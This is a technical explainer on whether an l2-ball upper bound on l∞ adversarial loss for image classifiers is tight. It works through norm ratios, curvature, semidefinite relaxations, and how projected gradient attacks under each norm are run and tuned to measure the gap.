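# Testing whether an l2 upper bound on l∞ adversarial loss is tight, using projected gradient attacks

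## Adversarial loss, norm balls and upper bounds

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a trained model give a wrong answer. In image classification, a change too slight for a person to notice can change the label the network assigns. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported this effect in neural networks in 2013, and researchers have since worked extensively on training networks that resist it.

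Much of that work centers on the largest loss that any permitted perturbation can cause on a given input. This maximum is usually infeasible to compute for networks of practical size, so some training methods search a larger, more convenient set of perturbations and accept an overestimate. Determining how large the overestimate is, and whether running attacks can measure it, requires a few definitions.

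### Loss and error

A classifier takes an input x (for an image, a list of d pixel values) and returns a probability for each class. Its classification error on an example with true label y is 0 if the most probable class is y, and 1 otherwise. People care about this error, but they can't minimize it with gradient descent, the usual training procedure. Gradient descent lowers a function by following its slope in small steps, and the classification error is flat except where it jumps between 0 and 1. So people train on the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability the classifier assigns to the true class. This loss is 0 when p = 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0.

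Maximising the loss can fail to find a misclassification even when one exists. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that works out as follows with ten classes. Suppose one perturbation leaves the network almost undecided, with probability 0.11 on the true class, 0.09 on one other class and 0.10 on each of the remaining eight. The label is right, but the cross-entropy is about 2.2. Another perturbation leads to 0.49 on the true class and 0.51 on a wrong one, which makes the label wrong with a cross-entropy of only about 0.7. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy therefore picks the first perturbation and misses the adversarial example.

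Cross-entropy can keep increasing after an image is already misclassified. A loss of 20 means that the network gave the true class a probability of about two in a billion. A loss of 40 means a far smaller probability, but either way the image counts as one classification error. A few images that the network misclassifies with high confidence can therefore account for most of the average cross-entropy over many images.

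### Two ways to measure a perturbation

The perturbation is a vector δ with d coordinates, one for each pixel value. Its l∞ norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest absolute value of any coordinate. Its l2 norm, ‖δ‖₂, is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared coordinates. A ball is the set of all perturbations whose norm is at most some radius. The l∞ ball of radius ε is a box containing every perturbation that changes no pixel value by more than ε, however many values it changes. The l2 ball of radius r is round, and within it an attacker can trade a large change to a few pixel values for small changes to all of them.

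For an image with four pixel values, the perturbation (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1) has l∞ norm 0.1 and l2 norm 0.2, while (0.2, 0, 0, 0) has norm 0.2 in both. Both perturbations lie in the l2 ball of radius 0.2, but only the first, which is evenly spread, lies in the l∞ ball of radius 0.1.

Neither the l2 nor the l∞ norm captures which perturbations people can see. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes the l∞ limit as a common stand-in for "imperceptible", which is hard to define formally.

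The adversarial loss of a network on an input is the largest loss that a perturbation from a stated set can produce. For the l∞ ball, with L for the loss and w for the network's parameters, it is

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; w).

Training for robustness then means looking for parameters that make this worst case small on average:

min over w of the average, over examples (x, y), of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; w) ].

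This is the min-max objective, which Aleksander Madry and colleagues made the standard starting point in 2018. The inner maximization searches for the perturbation of each input that most increases the loss, and the outer minimization adjusts the network to reduce that loss.

### Why nobody simply computes the inner maximum

Most of the theory concerns ReLU networks, whose hidden units output the larger of zero and their input. Such a network divides the input space into regions and computes a linear function on each. Maximising a linear function over the part of a box that falls in one region is easy, but the number of regions can grow as n^((ℓ−1)d) for a network with ℓ layers, n units per hidden layer and d inputs (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025, *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*). Even for the thumbnail-sized colour images of CIFAR-10,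 a standard test set, d is 3,072.

Froese and colleagues prove that, under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, going through the regions one by one is essentially the best any algorithm can do in general. Even approximating the maximum of a ReLU network over a region with flat sides, to within any constant factor, is NP-hard. The region in their proof is a box, like the l∞ ball.

These theorems concern worst-case networks, and a particular trained network may be easier. Verification has also improved greatly in practice. In 2018 Raghunathan and colleagues reported that exact methods could take several hours or longer on a single example, for networks with a few hundred hidden units. At the 2026 edition of an annual competition for verification tools, one benchmark used image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. Tools had about 100 seconds per question on average to prove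 that no permitted perturbation changes the label, or to find one that does. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call neural network verification an open problem. Training also requires more than a yes or no about the label. It requires the size of the maximum loss on every example, recomputed as the parameters change.

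### Bounds from below and from above

An attack is any procedure that returns a permitted perturbation. The loss at that perturbation is a lower bound on the adversarial loss, which is the maximum over all permitted perturbations. The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a gradient step to increase the loss and then projects back into the ball. If PGD finds a loss of 3, the adversarial loss is at least 3, but we can't tell from the attack how much higher it is.

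A relaxation gives an upper bound by replacing the hard maximisation with an easier problem whose answer is at least as large. Computing that answer, or proving an upper limit on it, gives a certified bound that holds against every attack in the set, including attacks not yet invented.

Raghunathan and colleagues set the whole ordering out in one line. They work with the margin f, the score of a wrong class minus the score of the right one, which is positive when the network errs:

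f(attack) ≤ f(best attack) ≤ f(x) + ε · max ‖∇f‖₁ ≤ f_QP ≤ f_SDP.

The leftmost step holds because both attacks draw from the same ball, so the best one reaches at least as high a margin as any other. The next step follows the straight line from x to the perturbed input. No coordinate moves by more than ε, so the margin cannot rise by more than ε times the largest value in the ball of ‖∇f‖₁, the sum of the absolute slopes. This step is exact for a linear function, because its slopes are the same everywhere and an attacker can reach the bound by moving each coordinate by ε in the direction that raises the margin.

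The quantity f_QP applies to networks with one hidden layer, where the slopes of f depend on the input only through the slopes of the hidden units, each of which lies between 0 and 1. Raghunathan and colleagues let the hidden units' slopes take any values in that range, even combinations that no real input produces, which leaves a quadratic function to maximise. That problem resembles Max-Cut, which is NP-hard, so they relax it again into a semidefinite program, a convex problem that standard solvers can handle. Its value, f_SDP, is at least as large as f_QP. Each step from the best attack to f_SDP can make the bound looser.

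The slack in a bound depends on the network as well as on the bound. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.1, Raghunathan and colleagues trained a network to make their own semidefinite bound small. PGD caused errors on 15% of test images, and the bound guaranteed that no attack could cause errors on more than 35%, so the true worst-case error was between those figures. A bound by Zico Kolter and Eric Wong, based on linear programming, was 99% for the same network, which is almost uninformative. On a network that Kolter and Wong had trained against their own bound, the error under PGD was 22%, their bound was 26%, and the semidefinite bound was 93%. It therefore makes little sense to call a bound tight without naming the network, because the same bound can be useless on one network and good on another of the same architecture, often because the second was trained against it.

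### Why train on an upper bound, and why tightness matters

Ordinary adversarial training replaces the inner maximum with the loss that an attack finds, and so minimises a lower bound. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the min-max objective in practice as an approximation to robust risk whose quality depends on the strength of the attack. Raghunathan and colleagues saw a danger in minimising a lower bound, because where the attack fails, the bound is far below the true maximum and the network looks more robust than it is. Minimising the bound will push training towards networks on which the attack fails, and may produce one that resists that attack and little else.

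An upper bound has the opposite bias. Where it is loose, it overstates the network's adversarial loss, so the optimiser tends to avoid those parameters. If training reduces the bound for some input to 0.3, the adversarial loss on that input is guaranteed to be at most 0.3, although it need not fall at every step that lowers the bound.

The upper bound's guarantee is of little use if the bound is far above the true worst-case loss. Gradient descent minimizes only the bound, so when the bound is very loose, a step that lowers it may not reduce the worst-case loss. The step may also reduce the network's accuracy by making it robust to perturbations that an attacker isn't allowed to use.

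A tighter bound does not always make for better training, as that argument would suggest. In certified training, where the network minimises a computable upper bound, the best current results come from methods that pass a simple interval for each unit's output through the network layer by layer. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) calls this perhaps surprising, because the interval bound is relatively loose. Part of the explanation may be the effect seen on MNIST. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) cites evidence that training on interval bounds makes those bounds tighter on the resulting network. The more successful recent methods also combine an attack's lower bound with a verifier's upper bound, and according to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), being able to move continuously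 between the two matters a great deal for performance. A loose bound is therefore a reason to be suspicious of a method, but not enough to reject it.

### The l2 surrogate bound and its two gaps

The relaxations above give an upper bound by simplifying the network. Another approach keeps the network unchanged and enlarges the set of perturbations. An l2 ball of radius √d·ε, the matched radius, contains the l∞ ball of radius ε, so the maximum loss over the l2 ball is at least as large as the maximum over the l∞ ball. We call the maximum over the l2 ball the l2 surrogate bound. *SOAR* (Ma, Faghri and colleagues, 2020) uses this bound to derive a training penalty, because a quadratic approximation of the loss is easier to maximise over an l2 ball than over an l∞ ball.

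In statistics, a surrogate loss is a smooth function that stands in for classification error, as cross-entropy does. A surrogate is consistent if classifiers that drive it to its minimum also drive the error to its minimum. Many common convex losses are consistent in ordinary classification, but once an adversary may perturb the inputs, no convex loss is consistent for every distribution of data. Frank (2025) recounts this result in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, but adds that the known counterexample is fairly atypical. Consistency also describes only the limit. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) points out that of two classifiers, the one with the smaller surrogate risk can still have the larger error.

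The discussion above concerns surrogates that change the loss function. The l2 surrogate bound keeps the loss function and changes the set of perturbations, so its tightness is a separate question. Papers on robustness also use "surrogate" in different senses. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) uses "surrogate adversarial loss" for an upper bound on the adversarial loss, and "l2 surrogate bound" follows this usage. Ma and colleagues use "surrogate loss" for the loss that a particular attack finds, which is a lower bound on the adversarial loss.

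The true gap is the exact l2 surrogate bound minus the exact l∞ adversarial loss. It is never negative, and the bound is tight when the gap is near zero. Both terms are maxima of a network's loss over a ball. A solver can compute the value of a semidefinite program, but no comparable routine computes the exact l2 surrogate bound of a large network. The measured gap is instead the loss found by an attack in the l2 ball minus the loss found by an attack in the l∞ ball.

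Suppose the l∞ attack reaches a loss of 2 and the l2 attack reaches a loss of 5, for a measured gap of 3. If the exact maxima are 4.8 and 5.1, the true gap is 0.3 and the bound is nearly tight. If the maxima are 2 and 9, the true gap is 7. The attack results fit both cases, so whether the attacks can measure the true gap accurately depends on how close each comes to the maximum in its own ball.

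## Replacing the l∞ ball with an l2 ball, and what it costs

The l2 surrogate bound rests on a short calculation. If no coordinate of δ exceeds ε in absolute value, then

‖δ‖₂² = δ₁² + … + δ_d² ≤ d·ε²,

and so ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d·ε. Every perturbation in the l∞ ball therefore lies in the l2 ball of the matched radius, and the upper bound holds whatever the network and whatever the loss function.

The l2 ball of radius √d·ε is the smallest centred l2 ball that contains the l∞ ball. The l∞ ball is a cube, and its corners, where every coordinate changes by exactly ε, are √d·ε from the centre. The l2 ball's surface touches the cube at those corners and lies outside it everywhere else. The gap is largest along the coordinate axes, where the cube extends to ε and the l2 ball extends to √d·ε. Attacks on images usually also keep every pixel value between 0 and 1, and the containment still holds if both balls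 have this restriction.

### Why a ball is easier to search than a cube

Ma and colleagues accept the larger set for the sake of a quadratic approximation to the loss, its second-order Taylor expansion around the input x,

L(x) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and H is the Hessian, the d-by-d matrix of second derivatives. Maximising such a quadratic over a cube is NP-hard in general. The difficulty is already there when g is zero and the function curves upward in every direction. The maximum is then at a corner, and a cube in d dimensions has 2^d corners. For a CIFAR-10 image that is a number with 925 digits. Max-Cut, the problem of splitting the nodes of a graph into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them, has exactly this form. Each node is a coordinate, its sign gives its group, and the quadratic counts the links between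 the groups. A fast method for every quadratic on the cube would therefore solve Max-Cut.

Rotating an l2 ball doesn't change it, so we can align the axes with the eigenvectors of H, which splits the quadratic into one separate term per axis. If g is zero, the best perturbation goes the full radius along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. The power method finds that direction by repeatedly multiplying a starting vector by H. If g is non-zero, the only extra step is a search over a single number.

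The power method also uses only products of the Hessian H with vectors, so it avoids writing out H, which has about 9.4 million entries for one CIFAR-10 image. The difference between two nearby gradients approximates such a product. Ma and colleagues considered semidefinite programming, which gives a tighter bound on the cube's maximum but requires the exact Hessian and is too slow to run at every training step.

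*Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) reports the same contrast in how hard it is to compute a matrix's operator norm, which is the most the matrix can stretch an input. If l2 norms measure both input and output, the operator norm is the largest singular value, which is easy to compute. If the input limit is l∞ and the output norm is l2 or l1, the problem is NP-hard. It is also NP-hard with an l2 input limit and an l1 output norm, so an l2 limit on the input doesn't always make the problem easy.

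Switching to an l2 ball makes it tractable to maximize the Taylor expansion of the loss, but not the network's true loss. The expansion can lie below the true loss, so its maximum over the ball is not guaranteed to be an upper bound on the true loss. This error is separate from the error caused by using a larger set. The rest of this section is about the larger set.

### The cost for a linear function

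For a linear function with slopes g = (g₁, …, g_d), both maxima have simple formulas. In the cube, the largest rise is ε‖g‖₁, or ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. In the ball, the best perturbation points along g and uses the whole radius, for a rise of √d·ε‖g‖₂. Dividing the second by the first gives the norm ratio,

√d·‖g‖₂ / ‖g‖₁,

the factor by which the l2 ball overstates the rise. It does not depend on ε, or on the overall size of the gradient.

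The norm ratio is also the root mean square of the absolute slopes divided by their mean, so it measures how uneven the slopes are. It ranges from 1, when all the |g_i| are equal and the bound is exact, to √d, when only one slope is non-zero. With k non-zero slopes, the ratio is at least √(d/k), so it is at least 10 for a gradient that is non-zero for only 1% of the pixel values.

The overstatement is much smaller when the slopes are drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero. The mean absolute value of such a variable is √(2/π) ≈ 0.8 times its standard deviation, so the norm ratio in high dimensions is close to √(π/2) ≈ 1.25. The larger ball then overstates the rise by about a quarter, whether the image has a thousand pixel values or a million.

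For g = (3, 1, 1, 1) and ε = 0.1, the absolute slopes add up to 6, so the cube allows a rise of 0.600. The Euclidean length of g is √12 and the matched radius is 0.2, so the ball allows a rise of 0.693, and the norm ratio is 1.15. The best perturbation in the ball is about (0.173, 0.058, 0.058, 0.058), which exceeds the l∞ limit on the steep coordinate and stays below it on the other three.

How uneven a real network's gradients are depends on its training. For small perturbations, l∞ adversarial training acts roughly like a penalty on the l1 norm of the gradient, and *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2024) concludes from this that such training should make gradients sparser. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) reports this effect in ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, whose gradients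 were sparser when the l∞ perturbations in training were larger. Training against l2 attacks did not have this effect.

That comparison included Hoyer sparsity, which is a function of ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂. In high dimensions, a Hoyer sparsity of s corresponds to a norm ratio of about 1/(1 − s). Gaussian slopes have a sparsity of about 0.2, which gives a ratio of about 1.25, while a sparsity of 0.5 would give a ratio of about 2. Training a network to resist l∞ attacks therefore tends to make the l2 surrogate bound looser in relative terms. The absolute gap can still shrink, because the same training makes the whole gradient smaller.

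### When a network is linear enough

The norm ratio is accurate for a network only if its loss is close to linear across the whole l2 ball, including the parts outside the cube. Suppose the loss differs from its linear approximation by at most ω anywhere in that ball. The maxima over the ball and the cube are then each within ω of their linear values, so the gap between them is within 2ω of ε(√d‖g‖₂ − ‖g‖₁). The formula is informative when ω is small compared with that difference.

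Adversarial training keeps a linear approximation of the network accurate farther from the input. Roth and colleagues tested this on a seven-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, comparing its last hidden layer with a linear prediction as they perturbed test images in random and adversarial directions. With ordinary training, the prediction failed close to the image, but with adversarial training it stayed good out to about the radius of the attacks used in training. This radius was 1.75 in the l2 norm, almost exactly the matched radius for the usual CIFAR-10 limit of ε = 8/255.

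Those networks had trained against l2 attacks, so the result does not show what happens to a network trained only on l∞ perturbations. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, give figures for that case. They used sampling to estimate the linear approximation's error, meaning the most that the margin (the best wrong class's output minus the right class's) rises above the approximation within a given l2 distance. For an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the estimated error at distance 1.0 was 3.13. The gradient's average length was 3.05, so the error was slightly larger than the average linear rise. After l∞ adversarial training at ε = 8/255, the error at the same distance was 0.06 and the average linear rise was 0.40.

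Their figures stop at 1.0, short of the matched radius of 1.74. If the error keeps growing with the square of the distance, as it does under constant curvature, it would reach about 0.18 at the matched radius, compared with a linear rise of about 0.70. The norm ratio would then be a fair first estimate for an adversarially trained network, but it is of little use for an ordinary one.

Neither study measured the cross-entropy loss, which is nonlinear even when the network's scores are linear. With two classes the loss is log(1 + e^m), where m is the margin. Suppose the norm ratio is 1.25, and perturbations can raise m by 4 in the cube and by 5 in the ball. For an image that the network gets confidently right, with m = −5, the loss rises from 0.007 to 0.31 in the cube and to 0.69 in the ball, so the ball's increase is more than twice the cube's. For an image that the network gets badly wrong,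 with m = 5, the loss rises from about 5 to 9 in the cube and to 10 in the ball, and the ratio of the increases is 1.25. The same gradient can therefore give quite different loss ratios, depending on how confident the network was before the perturbation.

### The cost for a quadratic function

Curvature can loosen the bound much more than slope can. If the largest eigenvalue λ of H is positive, the quadratic term δᵀHδ alone has a maximum of dε²λ over the matched l2 ball, which the attacker reaches by moving the full radius along the top eigenvector.

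If all entries of that eigenvector have the same absolute value, the full-radius perturbation changes every coordinate by exactly ε. This perturbation reaches a corner of the cube, so the two maxima are equal and the bound is exact. If instead all the curvature lies along one coordinate, the maximum over the cube is only ε²λ, and the maximum over the ball is d times larger. For CIFAR-10 that factor is 3,072, whereas the worst factor for a linear function is about 55.

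In an intermediate case, H curves along a single direction v, and the overstatement is the square of the norm ratio of v. This factor is π/2, or about 1.57, if v has Gaussian entries.

The logistic classifier that Ma and colleagues analyse is an example. Its score is linear with weights w, so the gradient and curvature of its loss both point along w. Replacing the l∞ cube with the l2 ball multiplies the linear term of the expansion by the norm ratio of w and the quadratic term by the square of that ratio. The bound therefore gets looser as the perturbation grows, because the quadratic term accounts for more of the increase in loss.

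### How large the matched radii are

The table gives the matched l2 radius for common l∞ limits on three image datasets, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Images | Coordinates, d | ε | Matched radius, √d·ε | dε² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.3 | 8.4 | 70.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 1.74 | 3.0 |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 pixels | 150,528 | 4/255 | 6.1 | 37.0 |

The last column indicates how many coordinates can move all the way from 0 to 1 within the l2 ball. Moving k coordinates this far produces a perturbation of length √k, and the ball has radius ε√d, so k can be at most dε². On MNIST that is 70 of the 784 pixels, enough to erase or draw part of a pen stroke and perhaps change which digit the image shows. Within the l∞ ball, no pixel can change by more than 0.3.

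On CIFAR-10, the l2 ball has just enough room to change 3 of the 3,072 coordinates across their full range. Each pixel has three colour values, so this is enough to turn one pixel from black to white. On ImageNet, there is room to do this to 12 of about 50,000 pixels. These are the most concentrated perturbations, and an attacker can also spread the change over more coordinates. For example, changing only a quarter of the coordinates allows a change of 2ε to each. On CIFAR-10 that is 16/255 per coordinate, a far less unusual perturbation than a single white pixel.

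Based on these numbers, the swap seems more worrying on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, but they don't determine the size of the true gap, which also depends on the network. Allowing a white dot in the l2 ball could raise the bound a great deal if the network relies heavily on a few pixels, but it might not matter if the dot hardly changes the network's output.

### Why the volume ratio is a poor guide

Ma and colleagues argue that the bound may be loose because the l∞ ball fills so little of the l2 ball that replaces it. A square fills about 64% of the circle around it, and a cube about 37% of the sphere around it. In high dimensions the share falls by roughly half with each added dimension, and for CIFAR-10 it is about 10⁻⁹⁶⁶.

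The conclusion does not follow from the volumes alone. For a linear function with equal absolute slopes in every coordinate, the best perturbation in the ball is a corner of the cube, so the true gap is exactly zero however small the cube's share of the volume. Volume in high dimensions is also very sensitive to small changes in size. Shrinking a ball's radius by 1% in 3,072 dimensions leaves about 4 parts in 10¹⁴ of its volume, but lowers the maximum rise of any linear function over the ball by 1%.

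How much a linear function can increase within each set depends on how far the set extends in the direction of the gradient. In a random direction, the cube extends about 80% as far as the ball, which is the reciprocal of the Gaussian norm ratio of 1.25.

The volume shows how much of the ball lies outside the cube, where a high loss would loosen the bound. A network's loss could have a high peak in the ball far from the cube, and the geometry of the two shapes doesn't limit its height. Whether a particular network has such peaks has to be tested empirically, and Ma and colleagues followed their volume argument with a comparison of attacks.

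### Tighter sets that are still tractable

The ball is only one of many round sets that contain the cube. Choose any positive weights u₁, …, u_d and consider the ellipsoid

u₁δ₁² + … + u_dδ_d² ≤ ε²(u₁ + … + u_d).

Every perturbation in the cube satisfies this constraint, because each δ_i² is at most ε². Equal weights give the l2 ball of matched radius, while unequal weights give an ellipsoid that is narrower along some coordinates and wider along others. Rescaling the coordinates turns the ellipsoid into a ball, so methods that maximise a quadratic over a ball still work.

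For a linear function, weights proportional to |g_i| remove the gap. In the example with g = (3, 1, 1, 1) and ε = 0.1, the weights (3, 1, 1, 1) give the ellipsoid 3δ₁² + δ₂² + δ₃² + δ₄² ≤ 0.06. The function's maximum over this ellipsoid is 0.600, the same as over the cube, compared with 0.693 over the ball. The ellipsoid reaches only 0.14 along the steep coordinate, compared with 0.2 for the ball, but it reaches further along the other three. Weights proportional to |w_i| also make the bound exact for the logistic classifier above, despite its curvature.

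If we choose the weights from the gradient alone, a slope close to zero gets a weight close to zero, and the ellipsoid becomes very long in that direction. This is harmless if the function is linear, but if it has curvature in that direction, the bound could be far worse than the ball's. The weights therefore have to account for H as well.

Suppose the weights are large enough that u₁δ₁² + … + u_dδ_d² is at least δᵀHδ for every δ. Then, for every perturbation in the cube,

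δᵀHδ ≤ u₁δ₁² + … + u_dδ_d² ≤ ε²(u₁ + … + u_d).

Any weights that meet the condition give a valid upper bound, and finding the ones with the smallest sum is a semidefinite program. If all the weights must be equal, the smallest permitted value is λ, and the bound is dε²λ, the same as for the l2 ball. The semidefinite bound is therefore never worse than the ball's bound on a quadratic term of this kind. When the curvature lies on one coordinate, all the weight can go there, which removes the factor of d from the bound.

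Yurii Nesterov proved in the 1990s that this semidefinite bound is at most π/2 times the true maximum over the cube, in any dimension, provided that H is positive semidefinite, meaning that δᵀHδ is never negative. The cross-entropy loss of a ReLU network meets this condition at almost every input, because the scores are linear within each region and cross-entropy is a convex function of the scores. The guarantee covers only the quadratic term, not the gradient term. For quadratics that curve downward in some directions, the ratio of the bound to the true maximum can grow slowly with the dimension.

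The main objection to all this is the amount of computation, some of which can be avoided. The semidefinite bound of Raghunathan and colleagues for networks with one hidden layer has the same structure but uses a different matrix, built from the network's weights. When the bound's adjustable weights are all zero, it reduces to the matrix's size times its largest eigenvalue, just like the bound from an l2 ball. They adjusted these weights by gradient descent along with the network's parameters, which requires only top eigenvectors at each step instead of a full semidefinite program. The resulting bounds were very close to those from solving the programs fully, which took about 10 minutes for each pair of classes.

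They also compared their bound with a simpler one that does use the matched l2 ball. The simpler bound is the product of √d·ε, the largest singular value of the first layer, and the l2 norm of the output weights. The semidefinite bound was tighter on all five MNIST networks they tested. The ball can account for only part of that difference, because multiplying the layers' norms also loosens the bound.

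*Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) extends the semidefinite approach to deeper networks. It expresses the limit on each input coordinate as a separate quadratic inequality, which for a centred cube is δ_i² ≤ ε². Adding the d inequalities gives ‖δ‖₂² ≤ dε², the l2 ball. The ball limits only the total squared perturbation, so replacing the cube with it loosens the bound most when a network's sensitivity is concentrated on a few coordinates.

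## Running projected gradient attacks under the two norms

The measured gap comes from running PGD in both balls. The loop is the same each time, but the step and the projection differ. With R for the radius (ε for the l∞ attack, √d·ε for the l2 attack), α for the step size and T for the number of iterations, the procedure is:

```
δ ← random perturbation in the ball, clipped so that x + δ is in [0, 1]
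best ← whichever of 0 and δ gives the higher loss
repeat T times:
    g ← gradient of L(x + δ, y) with respect to the input
    l∞ attack:  δ ← δ + α·sign(g)
                clip each coordinate of δ to [−R, R]
    l2 attack:  δ ← δ + α·g/‖g‖₂
                if ‖δ‖₂ > R, multiply δ by R/‖δ‖₂
    δ ← clip(x + δ, 0, 1) − x
    if L(x + δ, y) > L(x + best, y), then best ← δ
return best
```

The random start lets repeated runs explore different parts of the set. *Torchattacks* (2020), a software library of attacks, adds uniform noise between −ε and ε to each pixel value. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, that noise has an l2 length of about 1.0, compared with the matched radius of 1.74. A uniform draw from the l2 ball usually lands much closer to the surface, because nearly all of a high-dimensional ball's volume is there. In 3,072 dimensions, about 95% of draws have a length within 0.1% of the radius.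 The l2 attack then starts with a random perturbation that uses nearly the whole radius, and has to replace it with a useful one.

### Why the steps differ

Near the current point the loss is roughly linear, so a small step v changes it by about gᵀv. The best step is then the best perturbation of a linear function from the previous section, with α in place of the radius. If no coordinate of v may exceed α in absolute value, the best step moves each coordinate by α in the direction that increases the loss, which gives α·sign(g).

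Now suppose that the Euclidean length of v is at most α. The change gᵀv equals ‖g‖₂‖v‖₂ times the cosine of the angle between g and v. It is largest when v points along g and has length α, so the best step is α·g/‖g‖₂. Croce and Hein (2021) derive both steps this way in *Mind the Box*.

For the gradient g = (3, 1, 1, 1) and α = 0.1, the sign step is (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and the l2 step is about (0.087, 0.029, 0.029, 0.029). The sign step does not depend on how steep each slope is. Its Euclidean length is α√d when no slope is zero, while the l2 step has length α, so values of α are not directly comparable between the two attacks.

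Neither step shrinks when the gradient does. A plain gradient step, α·g, would barely change an image that the network classifies correctly with high confidence, because the cross-entropy is almost flat there. *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (Sun, 2026) compares scaled and unscaled steps, and also tries replacing the perturbation at each iteration with the boundary point in the new best direction. In the l2 ball that point is R·g/‖g‖₂, and on a purely quadratic function this update is the power method from the previous section. In Sun's tests on networks that approximate solutions of differential equations, replacing the perturbation was fast and often strong on two of the three benchmark equations, but could be too aggressive on the third, where adding up steps was more stable.

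### Projection and the pixel range

Projection replaces a point outside the set with the nearest point inside it. The l∞ ball, which is a cube, limits each coordinate separately, so clipping each coordinate to its limit gives the nearest point. For the l2 ball, the nearest point lies on the line to the centre, so the attack shortens the perturbation without changing its direction.

For images, the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) formulates PGD's task as maximising the loss while respecting the norm limit and keeping pixel values between 0 and 1. A pixel value of 0 can only go up, which removes half of its permitted range in the l∞ ball. With ε = 8/255, though, this affects only pixel values within 8 levels of either end of the usual 0–255 scale. The constraint removes part of the l2 ball of radius 1.74 on every image, because the ball extends further along each coordinate axis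 than any pixel value can move.

For ε up to 0.5, restricting pixel values to [0, 1] doesn't reduce the l2 radius needed to contain the cube. Every pixel value can move by at least 0.5 in one direction or the other, so every coordinate can still change by the full ε. At least one corner of the cube therefore stays within the valid range, at distance √d·ε from the original image.

The pixel range complicates the l2 projection. For the l∞ attack, the radius and the pixel range each limit a coordinate to an interval, so clipping to one and then the other gives the exact nearest point. For the l2 attack, scaling the perturbation down to the radius and then clipping it to the pixel range gives a permitted point, but usually not the nearest one. Suppose two pixels have values 0.9 and 0.5, the radius is 0.5, and the perturbation before projection is (0.6, 0.6). Scaling gives (0.354, 0.354), and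 clipping then cuts the first coordinate to 0.1. The result has length 0.37, about a quarter less than the radius allows. The exact projection is (0.1, 0.49), which has length 0.5.

The exact projection isn't hard to compute. It divides every coordinate by the same number, clips to the pixel range, and adjusts the divisor until the length is R. The shortcut does less harm when the steps are small, because later iterations can use most of the leftover length on coordinates that can still move within the pixel range.

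Croce and Hein studied this problem for the l1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. They proved that the shortcut never lands further from the original image than exact projection does, and lands strictly closer under fairly weak conditions, so the attack cannot reach part of the permitted set. Exact projection raised the loss in almost all their comparisons. They expected the pixel range to matter most for l1 because its usual radius on CIFAR-10 is 12, compared with 0.5 for l2. But the matched l2 radius is more than three times the usual one, so there is more reason to distrust the shortcut here than in an ordinary l2 evaluation. There is even more reason on MNIST, where the matched radius is 8.4 and most pixels are black.

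### Step size, iterations and restarts

Whoever runs the attack has to choose the step size, the number of iterations, the number of restarts and which iterate to keep. The iterate to keep is the one with the highest loss. Every iterate is a permitted perturbation, so its loss is a lower bound on the adversarial loss, and the highest loss gives the tightest bound. The final iterate may not be the best one, because a fixed step can overshoot a peak.

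The attacker should also keep the highest loss for each image across restarts. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) uses a single random start because it studies the path of one attack. A tightness test needs the maximum loss, so it benefits from several starts. Each start adds the same amount of computation, so 50 restarts of 20 steps need about as many gradients as a single run of 1,000 steps.

The step size has to satisfy a reach condition. A perturbation that starts at zero and takes T steps of size α has a norm of at most α·T, so the attack can reach the boundary only if

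α·T ≥ R.

An attack that starts at a random point on one side of the ball must move a total of 2R to reach the opposite side. The table shows this calculation for the settings that Ma and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, where the l2 step size is 2.5r/100 for radius r and 100 iterations.

| | l∞ attack | l2 attack |
|---|---|---|
| Radius | 8/255 | 1.74 |
| Step size | 2/255 | 0.0435 |
| Iterations | 20 | 100 |
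| Steps needed to reach the boundary from the clean image | 4 | 40 |
| Steps needed to cross the whole ball | 8 | 80 |
| Total of all steps, divided by the radius | 5 | 2.5 |
| Euclidean length of one step | 0.435 | 0.0435 |

Both attacks meet the condition, but the l∞ attack has a much larger margin, since it reaches the boundary in a fifth of its iterations and the l2 attack needs two fifths. The l2 attack runs five times as many iterations and has a larger set to search, but each of its steps is a tenth as long in Euclidean distance, so its path can be at most half as long as the l∞ attack's.

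The reach calculation also assumes that every step goes in the same direction. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) finds that some standard step sizes never brought the perturbation to the boundary, and proposes choosing the step size as if the attack were a random walk. The distance covered then grows with √T instead of T. Under this model, the l2 attack above moves only 0.435 from its start, a quarter of the radius. A coordinate in the l∞ attack typically moves about 9/255, slightly more than its limit. Successive gradients are not independent, so real attacks travel farther than a random walk, but the l2 settings leave much less margin for steps that change direction.

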